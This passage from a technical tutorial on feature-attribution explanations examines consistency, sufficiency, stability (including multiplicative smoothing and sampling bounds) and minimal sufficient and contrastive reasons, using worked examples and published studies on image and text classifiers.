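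Conversely, an attribution can do well on probabilities and fail on classes. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compared eight attribution methods on recordings of city sounds. Integrated gradients had the highest insertion score, 0.732, but an input fidelity of zero. Grad-CAM scored 0.600 on insertion and 0.800 on input fidelity. One possible reason is that recordings in this dataset can have several labels, so the model can give one class a high probability and another class a higher one. The two scores also use different inputs, since insertion averages over a series of masks.

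More awkwardly, an explanation that marks no features can match the prediction, because a classifier gives every input some class, even a blank one. The four-feature model labels the empty input negative, with a probability of 0.622. An input with features 2, 3 and 4 but not feature 1 has a score of z = 2 − 4 + 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the model also labels it negative with a probability of 0.622. The empty mask is therefore consistent for this input and has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, although all three features affect the model's output.

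Some methods mark no features when a baseline input already gets the same prediction. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for small sets of features that are enough for a decision, and return no set when an average input would already get that decision. They call this "a sort of default decision" and note that it is hard to say what aspect of the input is responsible for it. The method in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) returns the empty set when the fully masked image keeps its class. Either rule is better than always marking, say, the top quarter of the features, since such a mask might preserve the prediction only because nearly any mask would.

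### Fragments that make no sense to people

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, that small consistent masks often look nonsensical. If the model is sensible, this suggests that consistency is not a good sign of a correct explanation, because a correct explanation should mark features that look like reasons for the prediction.

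Input reduction starts from a full sentence and repeatedly removes the least important word, meaning the one whose removal lowers the probability of the prediction least, as estimated from gradients. It continues for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible result, the procedure also tries several candidate words at each step. The remaining words still give the original prediction, so they form a consistent mask.

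They ran it on models for three tasks:

- SQuAD, in which the model answers a question about a paragraph;
- SNLI, in which it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither;
- VQA, in which it answers a question about a picture.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" removed words from inputs for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. It shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, leaving the rest of each input whole. On average, 2.3 words were left for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

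Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly. The last column of the table below comes from repeating the experiment after they trained the models further, as described in the next part of this section.

| Task | People's score, full input (%) | People's score, reduced input (%) | Reduced input after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
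| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the right answer. People did much worse on the reduced inputs in most rows, while the models' answers stayed the same. The contradictions are a partial exception, since people still got 60.6% of them right from the first sentence and a word or two of the second. When people chose between a reduced sentence and one shortened at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced one between 42% and 62% of the time, which is close to chance.

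In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say that a model overinterprets an input when it finds strong evidence for a class in a region with nothing meaningful in it. Their main experiments used three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the model's confidence in the predicted class, until 5% were left. The removed pixels were set to zero.

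The networks classified these fragments about as well as whole photographs. ResNet18, for example, got 94.8% of the fragments and 95.2% of the photographs right. All three networks were, on average, slightly more confident on the fragments. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the fragments got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get roughly 94% right on whole photographs.

In a control test with random fragments of the same size, the networks classified about 10% correctly. Masks that pass with 5% of the pixels are therefore rare on this dataset, and the search had found unusual ones. One network's score on the random fragments was 9.98% and varied by only 0.03 percentage points over five training runs. Random guessing on 10,000 test images would vary by about 0.3 points, so the network probably gave nearly every random fragment the same default class.

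On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for a standard network to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the border. For a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it.

### Bad explanations or true reports?

On one reading of these results, the fragments are bad explanations. The search tries many inputs unlike anything in the training data and keeps one that the model still assigns to the same class. Feng and colleagues say that their reduced sentences are more like adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) than explanations of the original prediction. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the models had not been trained to give low confidence on inputs that belong to no class.

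On the second reading, the fragments accurately show what bad models rely on. The wolf classifier that used snow was one such model. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful method should return them, and that a method that prefers sensible-looking features would leave users thinking the model works as intended. But this argument assumes that the model relies on the fragment when given the whole image, and consistency doesn't establish that.

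Carter and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on the 5% fragments alone and tested them on fragments of new photographs. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% when the fragments were random. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that a model can use on new images.

In contrast, other networks trained on whole photographs mostly misclassified the fragments found with one ResNet18. A second ResNet18 got only 25.8% of them right, and the two other kinds of network did about as badly. If the fragments held a general signal for the class, one would expect these networks to detect it more often. The new networks may instead have learned to infer the label from the first network's choice of pixels.

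The evidence from text is mixed too. When Feng and colleagues fed 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it gave the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests a pattern in the data rather than a quirk of one model. SNLI is likely to contain such a pattern, because other researchers had already shown that a model can learn the task fairly well without seeing the first sentence.

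Their further training supports the opposite conclusion. They continued to train each model on ordinary examples while also training it to spread its probability evenly over the answers to reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". People found the new reduced inputs easier in four of the five rows of the table. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not bring this improvement.

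If a model can stop responding to "did" and still answer full questions just as well, it probably didn't rely on that response to answer them. This isn't conclusive, since the extra training may also have changed how the model answers full questions. So the first reading seems more likely for SQuAD, while the second has decent support for SNLI.

The location of a fragment also depends partly on the search. In one CIFAR-10 network, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their procedure broke ties. A faster search found different fragments that were also sufficient, with many pixels at the edges. The border pixels on ImageNet came from this faster search, so they are weak evidence that the network ignores the object in the middle.

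Later work confirms that small fragments of an image are enough for newer models to give the same prediction. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched 1,000 ImageNet photographs for small sets of pixels that preserve the top class for each of 15 classifiers. The average set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the classifier. For one of the largest models, with about a billion parameters, the average was only 5.4%.

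Different classifiers needed different pixels. For photographs that the best model of each of five designs classified correctly, the overlap between two models' pixel sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But they also observe that a mostly blank image is unlike the training data, and that a model which still classifies it may simply cope well with such images rather than overfit.

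Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite, with sets for misclassified images larger by 2.6% of the image on average. The studies used different datasets and searches, and only Carter and colleagues required a minimum confidence, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

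### Stricter tests

Limiting the size of the mask rules out the mask of all ones, as does requiring the mask to be minimal, so that no smaller mask inside it passes. Both requirements also push the search towards fragments like "did". In the CIFAR-10 study, people's accuracy rose steadily with the share of pixels they could see, so the smallest masks were also the hardest to understand. Using a fixed size, with random masks of that size as a control, avoids rewarding masks just for being small.

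Another repair is to also require that removing the marked features changes the class. Kelly and Chockler call a mask complete if it passes both tests and no smaller mask inside it does. For the wash basin, a version that also requires a minimum confidence gives a larger set of pixels, with a probability of 0.757. Without those pixels, the model labels the photograph "toilet seat". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same idea of completeness to medical images.

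In the four-feature example, six of the 10 consistent masks pass the complement test. Four fail, including {2} and {4}. But {1} and {2, 4} both pass, and both are complete. The mask of all ones also passes, because the empty input is negative, so the complement test needs a limit on mask size too.

Paissan and colleagues train their audio masks on both tests at once. The paper describes the first test as favouring larger masks and the second as favouring smaller ones. The second claim seems mistaken, since a larger mask leaves less evidence in the complement. The separate penalty on mask size is more likely what keeps the masks small.

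The complement test also works badly for a default class. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) includes a dataset where the model classifies graphs (networks of points and links) by whether they contain a house-shaped pattern or a cycle. Removing the marked parts changed the prediction for every house graph, but for far fewer cycle graphs. Deleting links can destroy a house, but it can't turn a cycle into a house, because that takes an extra link. A low score on the cycle graphs therefore doesn't show that the masks are wrong.

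We can also compare probabilities instead of classes, as sufficiency does. This catches the fall from 0.6 to 0.04, but we have to decide how close the probabilities must be. Kelly and Chockler also look for complete masks that match the original confidence. For the wash basin, this took 82% of the image, which is too much to be a useful explanation. A threshold can also be too loose. Kelly and colleagues criticise a tool that accepts any set of patches reaching a chosen fraction of the original probability. If the fraction is low, or the model was unsure to begin with, an accepted set may not even have the right top class. It is safer to require both the same top class and a minimum probability.

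Comparing probabilities doesn't help when a blank input happens to match the original, as the empty mask did above. It also doesn't help us choose between explanations in the running example, since feature 1 alone matches the original probability only because the other effects cancel.

When several masks are sufficient, a report should include more than one. Suppose we require a probability of at least 0.9 in the example. Feature 1 reaches it alone. Features 2 and 4 each give only 0.818 alone, but together they give 0.971. The only minimal masks are therefore {1} and {2, 4}.

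The 2018 method of Carter and colleagues produces such lists. It finds one sufficient set, masks it out, and searches the remaining features for another, stopping when the features left no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a good score for aroma. But the list can be incomplete. In the four-feature example, the method would find {1} and then stop, because features 2, 3 and 4 together give only 0.378. Feature 3 keeps that score below the threshold, so the method would miss the second explanation.

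Listing every minimal sufficient mask is usually infeasible. An image with 64 patches can have up to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ of them, even though none can contain another. Even determining whether a second one exists can be very hard. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that this problem is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. A short list of sufficient masks therefore shows that the first one isn't unique, but it doesn't rule out others that aren't on the list.

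The most radical option is to build a model that predicts from the marked features alone. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train one network to draw a mask and another to classify the masked image, where noise with the same average and spread as the image replaces the removed regions. They expect the first network to keep the whole image without a penalty, so they add one that pushes the mask values towards a target distribution, with most values near 0 or 1 and an average of about 0.29.

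When a model makes its prediction from the masked image, we don't have to guess whether the marked regions were enough. But the mask can take values between 0 and 1, so a dimmed region still passes on some information. The network that produces the mask also receives the whole image, so the shape of the mask may give the classifier information that the visible pixels do not.

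## Does the prediction hold when more features are added?

A Vision Transformer, a common kind of image classifier, labels a photograph "loggerhead sea turtle". LIME selects some of the photograph's patches, and the model gives the same label when shown only those, so the mask is consistent. When Jin and colleagues reveal three more patches, the label changes to "coral reef". With every patch visible, the label is "loggerhead sea turtle" again.

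Consistency can't detect whether the prediction changes when some of the unmarked features are added, because it compares only the masked input with the full one. A mask is stable if the prediction is the same for every input that shows the marked features and some of the others.

DebugML, the same research group's blog, explains this test on the grounds that revealing more of an image should strengthen the evidence for the prediction. If a few extra patches can change the prediction, the mask probably left out something important. This sounds plausible for a photograph of a turtle, but it is less obvious for an input like the one in the running example, where feature 3 counts against the prediction.

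### Stability within a radius

Xue and colleagues call a mask α stable at x when

f(x⊙α′) ≅ f(x⊙α) for every α′ ≥ α,

where α′ ≥ α means that α′ marks every feature that α marks, and perhaps others. An added feature always has the value it has in x, so the definition doesn't cover what would happen if that value were different. The full input is one of the cases, so a stable mask is also consistent. (The mask of all ones is trivially stable, since there is nothing left to add.)

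If a mask marks 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ masks to check, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Xue warns students in the lecture slides that real models probably won't allow a guarantee of full stability. Xue and colleagues therefore define two weaker properties, each with a radius r:

- A mask is incrementally stable if adding any r or fewer features to it leaves its prediction the same.
- A mask is decrementally stable if removing any r or fewer unmarked features from the full input still gives the mask's prediction.

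Jin and colleagues call the first property hard stability.

In the four-feature model, where z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, the mask {1} isn't hard-stable even at radius 1, because adding feature 3 takes z from 2.5 to −1.5. It is decrementally stable at radius 1, because z stays positive when we remove any one of features 2, 3 and 4 from the full input. The mask {2} fails both tests at radius 1, because adding feature 3 to it flips the class, and so does removing feature 1 from the full input. The mask {1, 2} is fully stable, because z stays positive whether we add feature 3 (z = 0.5), feature 4 (z = 6.5) or both (z = 2.5).

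For a model this simple, it is enough to add to the mask every feature that counts against the prediction, and none that supports it, and check whether the predicted class changes. If it doesn't, no other addition can change it. In a neural network, the effect of a patch depends on which other patches are visible, so this one check is not enough.

A hard-stable mask can still give a different class from the full input. Feature 3 alone gives a negative prediction, which stays negative whichever single feature we add, so the mask {3} is hard-stable at radius 1. But the model's prediction for the full input is positive. To exclude such masks, Xue and colleagues report most of their results using only masks that are both consistent and stable.

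### A guarantee from averaging over masks

Xue and colleagues get a provable radius by changing the model so that no single feature can affect it much. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, starts with any classifier h and builds a new one, f, as follows:

1. Draw a random mask s that keeps each feature with probability λ.
2. Run h on x⊙s.
3. Average the class probabilities over many such masks.

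To evaluate a mask α, we apply it first, so h sees only the features that are in α and also survive the random draw. (Smoothing methods in other areas usually add noise instead. Xue and colleagues avoid this because noise added to a mask can turn a zero into something else and let the model see a feature that was supposed to be hidden.)

To derive the guarantee, suppose two masks differ in d features. The classifier h receives different inputs only if the draw s keeps at least one of those features, which happens with probability at most λd. When the inputs differ, the probability of a class can change by at most 1, so its average over all draws changes by at most λd.

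Adding d features can thus lower the top class by at most λd and raise the runner-up by at most λd, which narrows the gap between them by at most 2λd. The class can't change until the gap closes, so

certified radius = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities on the masked input. For example, with λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so no two added features can change the class. The same formula applied to the full input gives the decremental radius.

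The gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most 1/(2λ), which is 1 for λ = 1/2, 2 for λ = 1/4 and 4 for λ = 1/8. Guaranteeing that the prediction holds when even one feature is added therefore requires a model that loses, on average, at least half of its input each time it runs.

An exact average over independent random masks would take 2ⁿ runs of h. But the derivation depends only on the probability of keeping each feature and does not require the draws for different features to be independent. Xue and colleagues therefore give each feature a random position on a circle of 64 positions and keep the features inside a window that covers a fraction λ of the circle. Moving the window through all 64 positions produces 64 masks, and each feature appears in exactly a fraction λ of them. The average over those 64 runs is exact, so the guarantee has no sampling error.

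### What the guarantee costs

The certified radius is often much smaller than the true one. In the four-feature model with λ = 1/2, the mask {1, 2, 4} has smoothed class probabilities of 0.861 and 0.139, which give a certified radius of 0.72. Because features can only be added whole, a radius below 1 certifies nothing. But the smoothed model still predicts the positive class, with a probability of 0.611, when we add feature 3, the only one left.

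Xue and colleagues found a similar difference on real images. They ran an automated search on 250 ImageNet photographs for additions that would change the prediction, and the prediction often held until the additions covered as much as half of the image. The certified radii were far smaller. The true radius is somewhere between the two, because a search can miss additions that would change the prediction. DebugML reports that, with λ = 1/8 and the top 25% of SHAP scores, about 20% of 2,000 images were consistent and incrementally stable to a radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so an image that only just reaches that threshold has a guarantee for one patch at most.

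For a fixed λ, the certified radius is the confidence gap on the masked input divided by a constant, so it does not depend on which features are added. Ranking attribution methods by certified radius is therefore close to ranking them by the model's confidence on the marked features alone, which sufficiency also measures.

Smoothing also makes the model less accurate. An earlier draft of the paper by Jin and colleagues gives the accuracy of a smoothed Vision Transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and of a smoothed language model, RoBERTa, on tweets that express one of four emotions.

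| λ | Largest radius it can certify | Vision Transformer | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Xue and colleagues describe the drawback as small for these two kinds of model and larger for ResNet50. Their assessment is probably milder partly because they first trained each model further on inputs with random parts missing.

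More fundamentally, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. In the running example, smoothing with λ = 1/2 lowers the probability for the full input from 0.924 to 0.611. An organisation gets a guarantee about its decisions only if it makes them with the smoothed model, which takes 64 runs per prediction.

### The stability rate

Hard stability also doesn't measure how often adding features changes the prediction. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, an image has 196 patches and a mask marks 49 of them, which leaves 518,665 ways to add three. If even one of these changes the prediction, the mask is not hard stable at radius 3. The turtle example shows that at least one addition changes the prediction for that mask, but not whether such changes are common.

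Jin and colleagues therefore measure how often the prediction survives. Let Δᵣ(α) be the set of masks made by adding between 0 and r features to α. The stability rate is

τᵣ = the share of masks α′ in Δᵣ(α) for which f(x⊙α′) ≅ f(x⊙α).

They call this soft stability. A rate of 1 is the same thing as hard stability at that radius.

Masks that look alike can have different rates. For one photograph, DebugML shows LIME and SHAP masks that overlap heavily but have rates of 0.37 and 0.76 at radius 2.

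The four-feature model is small enough for us to count every case.

| Radius | Mask {1} | Mask {2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 6/7 | 5/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 6/8 = 3/4 |

At radius 1, for instance, the set for mask {1} contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and only {1, 3} changes the class. (The unchanged mask always agrees with itself, which raises the rate slightly when there are few features.)

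The rate can rise with the radius because a larger radius also includes masks in which several additions offset one another. Adding feature 3 to mask {1} flips the class, but adding it together with feature 2 or 4 doesn't. All the new cases for this mask at radii 2 and 3 agree, so its rate rises. Mask {2} has a second failure, {2, 3, 4}, which lowers its rate at radius 2. At radius 3 the only new case is the full input, which always agrees with a consistent mask. Under hard stability, however, a mask that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one.

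A good rate at a large radius therefore doesn't imply a good rate at a small one. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to compute a separate rate for each exact number of additions and report the lowest. The separate rates are 2/3, 1 and 1 for mask {1}, and 2/3, 2/3 and 1 for mask {2}. The lowest is 2/3 for both masks, so this version is more conservative but no longer gives them different scores.

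The definition also gives every mask in Δᵣ equal weight, and at small radii most masks add as many patches as the radius allows. With 147 unmarked patches, 98% of the masks within radius 3 add exactly three. At a radius of 100, a typical mask adds only about 74 patches, because masks that add about half of the unmarked patches are the most common. The rate hardly changes beyond a radius of about 90.

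### What 150 samples can certify

Counting every case is impractical for a real image, but the proportion is easy to estimate. Jin and colleagues draw N masks at random from Δᵣ(α), run the model on each, and record the share that keep the prediction. To make every mask equally likely, they first draw the number of features to add, with probability proportional to the number of masks with that many additions, and then choose that many features at random. This method works for any model and doesn't require smoothing.

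Their first bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can be from the true one. If

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within ε of the true stability rate. With ε and δ both 0.1, this gives 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. The number of features and the radius don't appear in the formula, because each sample is simply a yes or a no. Greater precision is expensive, however. An error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 requires 14,979 samples.

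In one example, the model labels a photograph as a cardoon, a relative of the artichoke. The estimated stability rate for the SHAP mask at radius 4 was 96.7%, or 145 of 150 samples. One addition of features changes the label to artichoke, with 50.19% confidence against 49.74% for cardoon. Like consistency, the stability rate does not take confidence into account, so this change counts as a complete failure even though the two labels are nearly tied.

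The second bound covers the case where every sample keeps the prediction. If the true rate is below 1 − ε, the chance that all N samples agree is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε),

which gives 21.9, or 22 samples, with the same ε and δ. So if 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can say with 90% confidence that at least 90% of additions do.

Jin and colleagues overstate this test by presenting it as a way to certify hard stability. Hard stability means that no addition within the radius changes the prediction, but the bound allows up to 10% of additions to change it. For a mask of 49 patches at radius 3, that is about 53,000 of the 529,544 possible masks. If only one of the 529,544 changed the class, the original mask wouldn't be hard-stable, but 22 samples would miss the failure 99.996% of the time. "Near-complete stability" would be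 a more accurate name for what the test certifies.

The 90% confidence means that a mask with a rate below 0.9 has less than a one in ten chance of passing, not that nine in ten of the masks that pass have a rate of at least 0.9. For example, if we test 100 masks that all have a true rate of 0.89, about eight will pass, and all eight will be below the threshold.

Random samples are also weak evidence about additions that someone picks on purpose. If an applicant's lawyer can choose which extra facts to bring up, it matters whether any addition changes the decision, not how many do. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

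### Which attribution methods give stable masks?

Jin and colleagues estimated stability rates for a Vision Transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, and for RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six TweetEval tasks, such as detecting irony or offensive language. The features were 16 × 16 pixel patches for images and tokens (words or pieces of words) for text. Each mask contained the 25% of features ranked highest by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, MFABA (another gradient-based method) or random scores. Each estimate used 150 samples.

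On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the two gradient-based methods, and all four beat the random masks. On text, Jin and colleagues found smaller differences, which made the methods hard to tell apart.

The image result is decent evidence that patches chosen by attribution methods keep the prediction stable more often than random patches do. An error of up to 0.1 on a single image matters much less in an average over 2,000. But the rate compares the prediction after each addition with the prediction from the mask alone, so the average can be high even if the masks don't give the same class as the full image. The experiments also used only square patches and 25% masks. Mask size matters because larger masks were more stable in a small test with ResNet18 in the earlier draft.

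The result on text may be weaker because the emotion task has only four classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet, so the prediction has fewer classes to change to when features are added. The tweets' short length may also contribute, since they average 28 tokens and a 25% mask leaves only about 21 to add. When a tweet runs out of tokens, the study repeats that tweet's last rate for all larger radii.

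Rates from sampling were usually much higher than those from multiplicative smoothing, especially for images. Smoothing certifies nothing beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), while sampling gives useful figures at radii of dozens of patches. Smoothing also failed to distinguish clearly between attribution methods. However, the two rates measure different things. For smoothing, Jin and colleagues plot the share of inputs for which provably no addition within the radius can change the smoothed model's class. For sampling, they plot the average share of additions that do not change the original model's class. For someone who needs a guarantee for a particular case, a smoothing score of 0.2 can therefore be more useful than a sampling score of 0.9.

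Xue and colleagues also compared methods by how many features each one needed. For each of 250 inputs per model, they added features in order of score until the mask was consistent and had certified incremental and decremental radii of at least 1. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most. Xue and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because many of the results were close.

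### Mild smoothing

Values of λ above 1/2 are too high for a hard guarantee, but Jin and colleagues found that smoothing with these values often raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They tested this on 200 images and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens. The improvement was largest for the two ResNets, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer.

All the masks in this experiment were random selections of 25% of the features. The higher rates therefore show that smoothing makes predictions harder to change, not that it makes explanations better. In the extreme case of λ = 0, the model receives no features and gives every input the same output, so every mask is perfectly stable even though the model is useless.

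Jin and colleagues explain the effect of smoothing by writing the model's output as a sum of weights, one for each set of features that is fully visible. A model that outputs 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both present has a single weight of 1, on the set {1, 2}. Random masking leaves a set of t features intact with probability λᵗ, so smoothing multiplies that set's weight by λᵗ and shrinks interactions among many features the most.

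They use this to show that if 1 − Q/γ is a lower bound on the original model's stability rate, then 1 − λQ/γ is a lower bound on the smoothed model's. Here γ is how far the output can move before the predicted class changes, and Q is a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights that adding features can bring in.

The proof has a gap because Q covers only sets made up entirely of added features. For the model that needs both features 1 and 2, with a mask of feature 1 alone, Q is 0. The lower bound on the stability rate is therefore 1, but adding feature 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Including sets that mix marked and added features fixes the bound and keeps the factor λ. The result still concerns only a lower bound, not the rate itself, and it treats γ as fixed, although smoothing can also reduce γ. With λ = 1/2, the probability for mask {1} in the running example falls from 0.924 to 0.651,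 much closer to the 0.5 boundary.

### Should more information leave the prediction unchanged?

The case for stability assumes that adding features to a good explanation shouldn't change the prediction. Xue and colleagues note that full stability requires the model to behave almost monotonically, meaning roughly that extra features never count against the predicted class. Few models behave this way, and often there is no reason they should.

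If adding a feature never lowers the probability of the predicted class in a two-class model, every consistent mask is also stable, and the stability test adds nothing to the consistency test. A consistent mask can fail the stability test only if adding some feature lowers that probability, and that feature may be good evidence against the prediction.

Suppose that, for the earlier patient with flu, the model predicts flu from sneezing and headache alone, stops predicting it when the absence of tiredness is added, and predicts it again when given the rest of the record. The mask of sneezing and headache would be unstable, even though it correctly lists two symptoms that support the diagnosis and the model's behaviour is reasonable.

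The sea turtle might be a similar case. If the three extra patches showed coral, "coral reef" was a sensible label for the visible part of the image. Alternatively, LIME may have missed the patches that mattered most, or the model may behave erratically on mostly blank images. The change of label fits all three explanations, and only the second is clearly a fault in the mask.

A better argument for stability doesn't need the premise. The full input contains the evidence against the prediction, and the model made the prediction anyway. A stable mask has enough supporting evidence to outweigh whatever else is in that input. In the running example, {1, 2} keeps the positive prediction when feature 3 is added, while {1} keeps it only if feature 2 or feature 4 is added as well. {1, 2} is therefore the better explanation of why the model predicted the positive class despite feature 3. {1} is still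 the right answer for someone who wants the strongest single piece of evidence, and its instability isn't a defect for that purpose.

Like consistency, stability also lets through masks such as {1, 2, 3}, which include a feature that counts against the prediction.

When a mask fails, the additions that caused the failure are more informative than the rate. Mask {1} has a rate of 3/4 at radius 1, and its single failure comes from adding feature 3. This feature lowers z by 4 wherever it appears, so it makes sense to report it as evidence against the prediction and leave the mask unchanged. If the failures had come from adding patches of blank sky, the more likely cause would be the model's behaviour on partial images.

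## Can agreement be proved for every value of the other features?

A stable mask can still fail when an unmarked feature takes a value that it doesn't have in the original input. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a small classifier for university admissions that can show how. It has four features, each positive (+) or negative (−):

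- W: the applicant has work experience.
- F: this is her first application.
- E: she passed the entrance exam.
- G: her grades meet the expected standard.

The classifier admits an applicant when its probability for the positive class is at least 0.5. For an applicant with the values (+, +, −, −), the probability is 0.255, so the classifier rejects her.

Suppose a mask marks only G, and the replacement value is "−". The masked input is (−, −, −, −), which the classifier also rejects, so the mask is consistent. It is also fully stable, because the classifier still rejects her whichever of the other three features we restore. But restoring E changes nothing, since her actual value for E is already "−". An applicant with equally poor grades who was positive on everything else would have a probability of 0.564 and be accepted.

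Whether the other features matter therefore depends on which values we let them take. The table compares two masks for the rejected applicant.

| Values of the unmarked features | Only G marked | E and G marked |
|---|---|---|
| All "−" | Rejected | Rejected |
| Random, with + and − equally likely | Rejected in 7 of 8 cases | Rejected in all 4 cases |
| Any values at all | Fails, because of (+, +, +, −) | Always rejected |

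The random standard depends on the probabilities we choose. This classifier is a naive Bayes model, so it also estimates how common each kind of applicant is. By those estimates, only 0.7% of applicants with poor grades are positive on the other three features, so the mask of G alone preserves the rejection 99.3% of the time, instead of 87.5%. The strictest standard requires only a list of the values each feature can take, not their probabilities.

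### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the same class for every value of the rest. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write this as

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every input z,

where the features in S come from x and the others come from z. (The sufficiency score is much weaker, since it tests a single replacement.)

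The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for minimal sufficient reasons, which stop being sufficient if any feature is dropped. Shih and colleagues call these PI-explanations, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic, and others call them abductive explanations. {E, G} is the only minimal sufficient reason for the rejected applicant.

In the running example with z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Each feature is either present or absent, so trying every value of the features outside a mask is the same as trying every way of adding them to it. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the masks that are both consistent and fully stable. Requiring minimality removes masks such as {1, 2, 3}, which pass both tests but include feature 3, which is evidence against the prediction.

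A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values we can change to get a different class. The rejected applicant has two minimal ones, {E} and {G}, since the classifier would admit her if she passed the exam or had better grades. The sufficient reason {E, G} explains the rejection, but if she plans to reapply, it is more useful to know that changing either feature would be enough.

The two kinds of reason determine each other. Take an applicant who is positive on all four features, whom the classifier admits.

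| Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|
| {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |

Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, we could change the class while keeping every feature in the sufficient reason fixed, which is impossible because fixing those features guarantees the class. Conversely, any set of features that overlaps every contrastive reason is sufficient, because changing the class would require changing at least one feature in the set. So if we know all the minimal reasons of one kind, we can work out all the minimal reasons of the other.

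### Finding a minimal reason with a solver

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a minimal sufficient reason by removing features one at a time:

1. Start with every feature in the set.
2. Choose a feature and use a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches x on the rest of the set but gets a different class.
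3. If the solver proves that there is none, drop the feature. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

One pass over the features is enough. If a feature had to stay at some point, it still has to stay after we drop others, because the same counterexample still applies.

The order in which the features are tested affects the result. For the applicant with four positive features, the order W, F, E, G gives {F, E, G}. The classifier admits her whatever the value of W, so W can be removed. With W free, making F, E or G negative can lead to a rejection, so those three must be kept. The order F, E, W, G gives {W, G}. Both sets are minimal, but only {W, G} has the smallest possible size.

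The solver can cover infinitely many inputs because it works with the network's equations instead of running the network on examples. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into linear constraints. Each neuron outputs either its input or zero, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 records which of the two it outputs. The solver then looks for values that satisfy these constraints, match the fixed features and give a different class.

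To find the smallest sufficient reason, they keep a list of contrastive reasons, propose the smallest set of features that overlaps all of them, and use the solver to check whether it is sufficient. If the check fails, the features that changed in the counterexample form a new contrastive reason, which they add to the list. The first set to pass must be the smallest, since every sufficient reason has to overlap every contrastive reason on the list.

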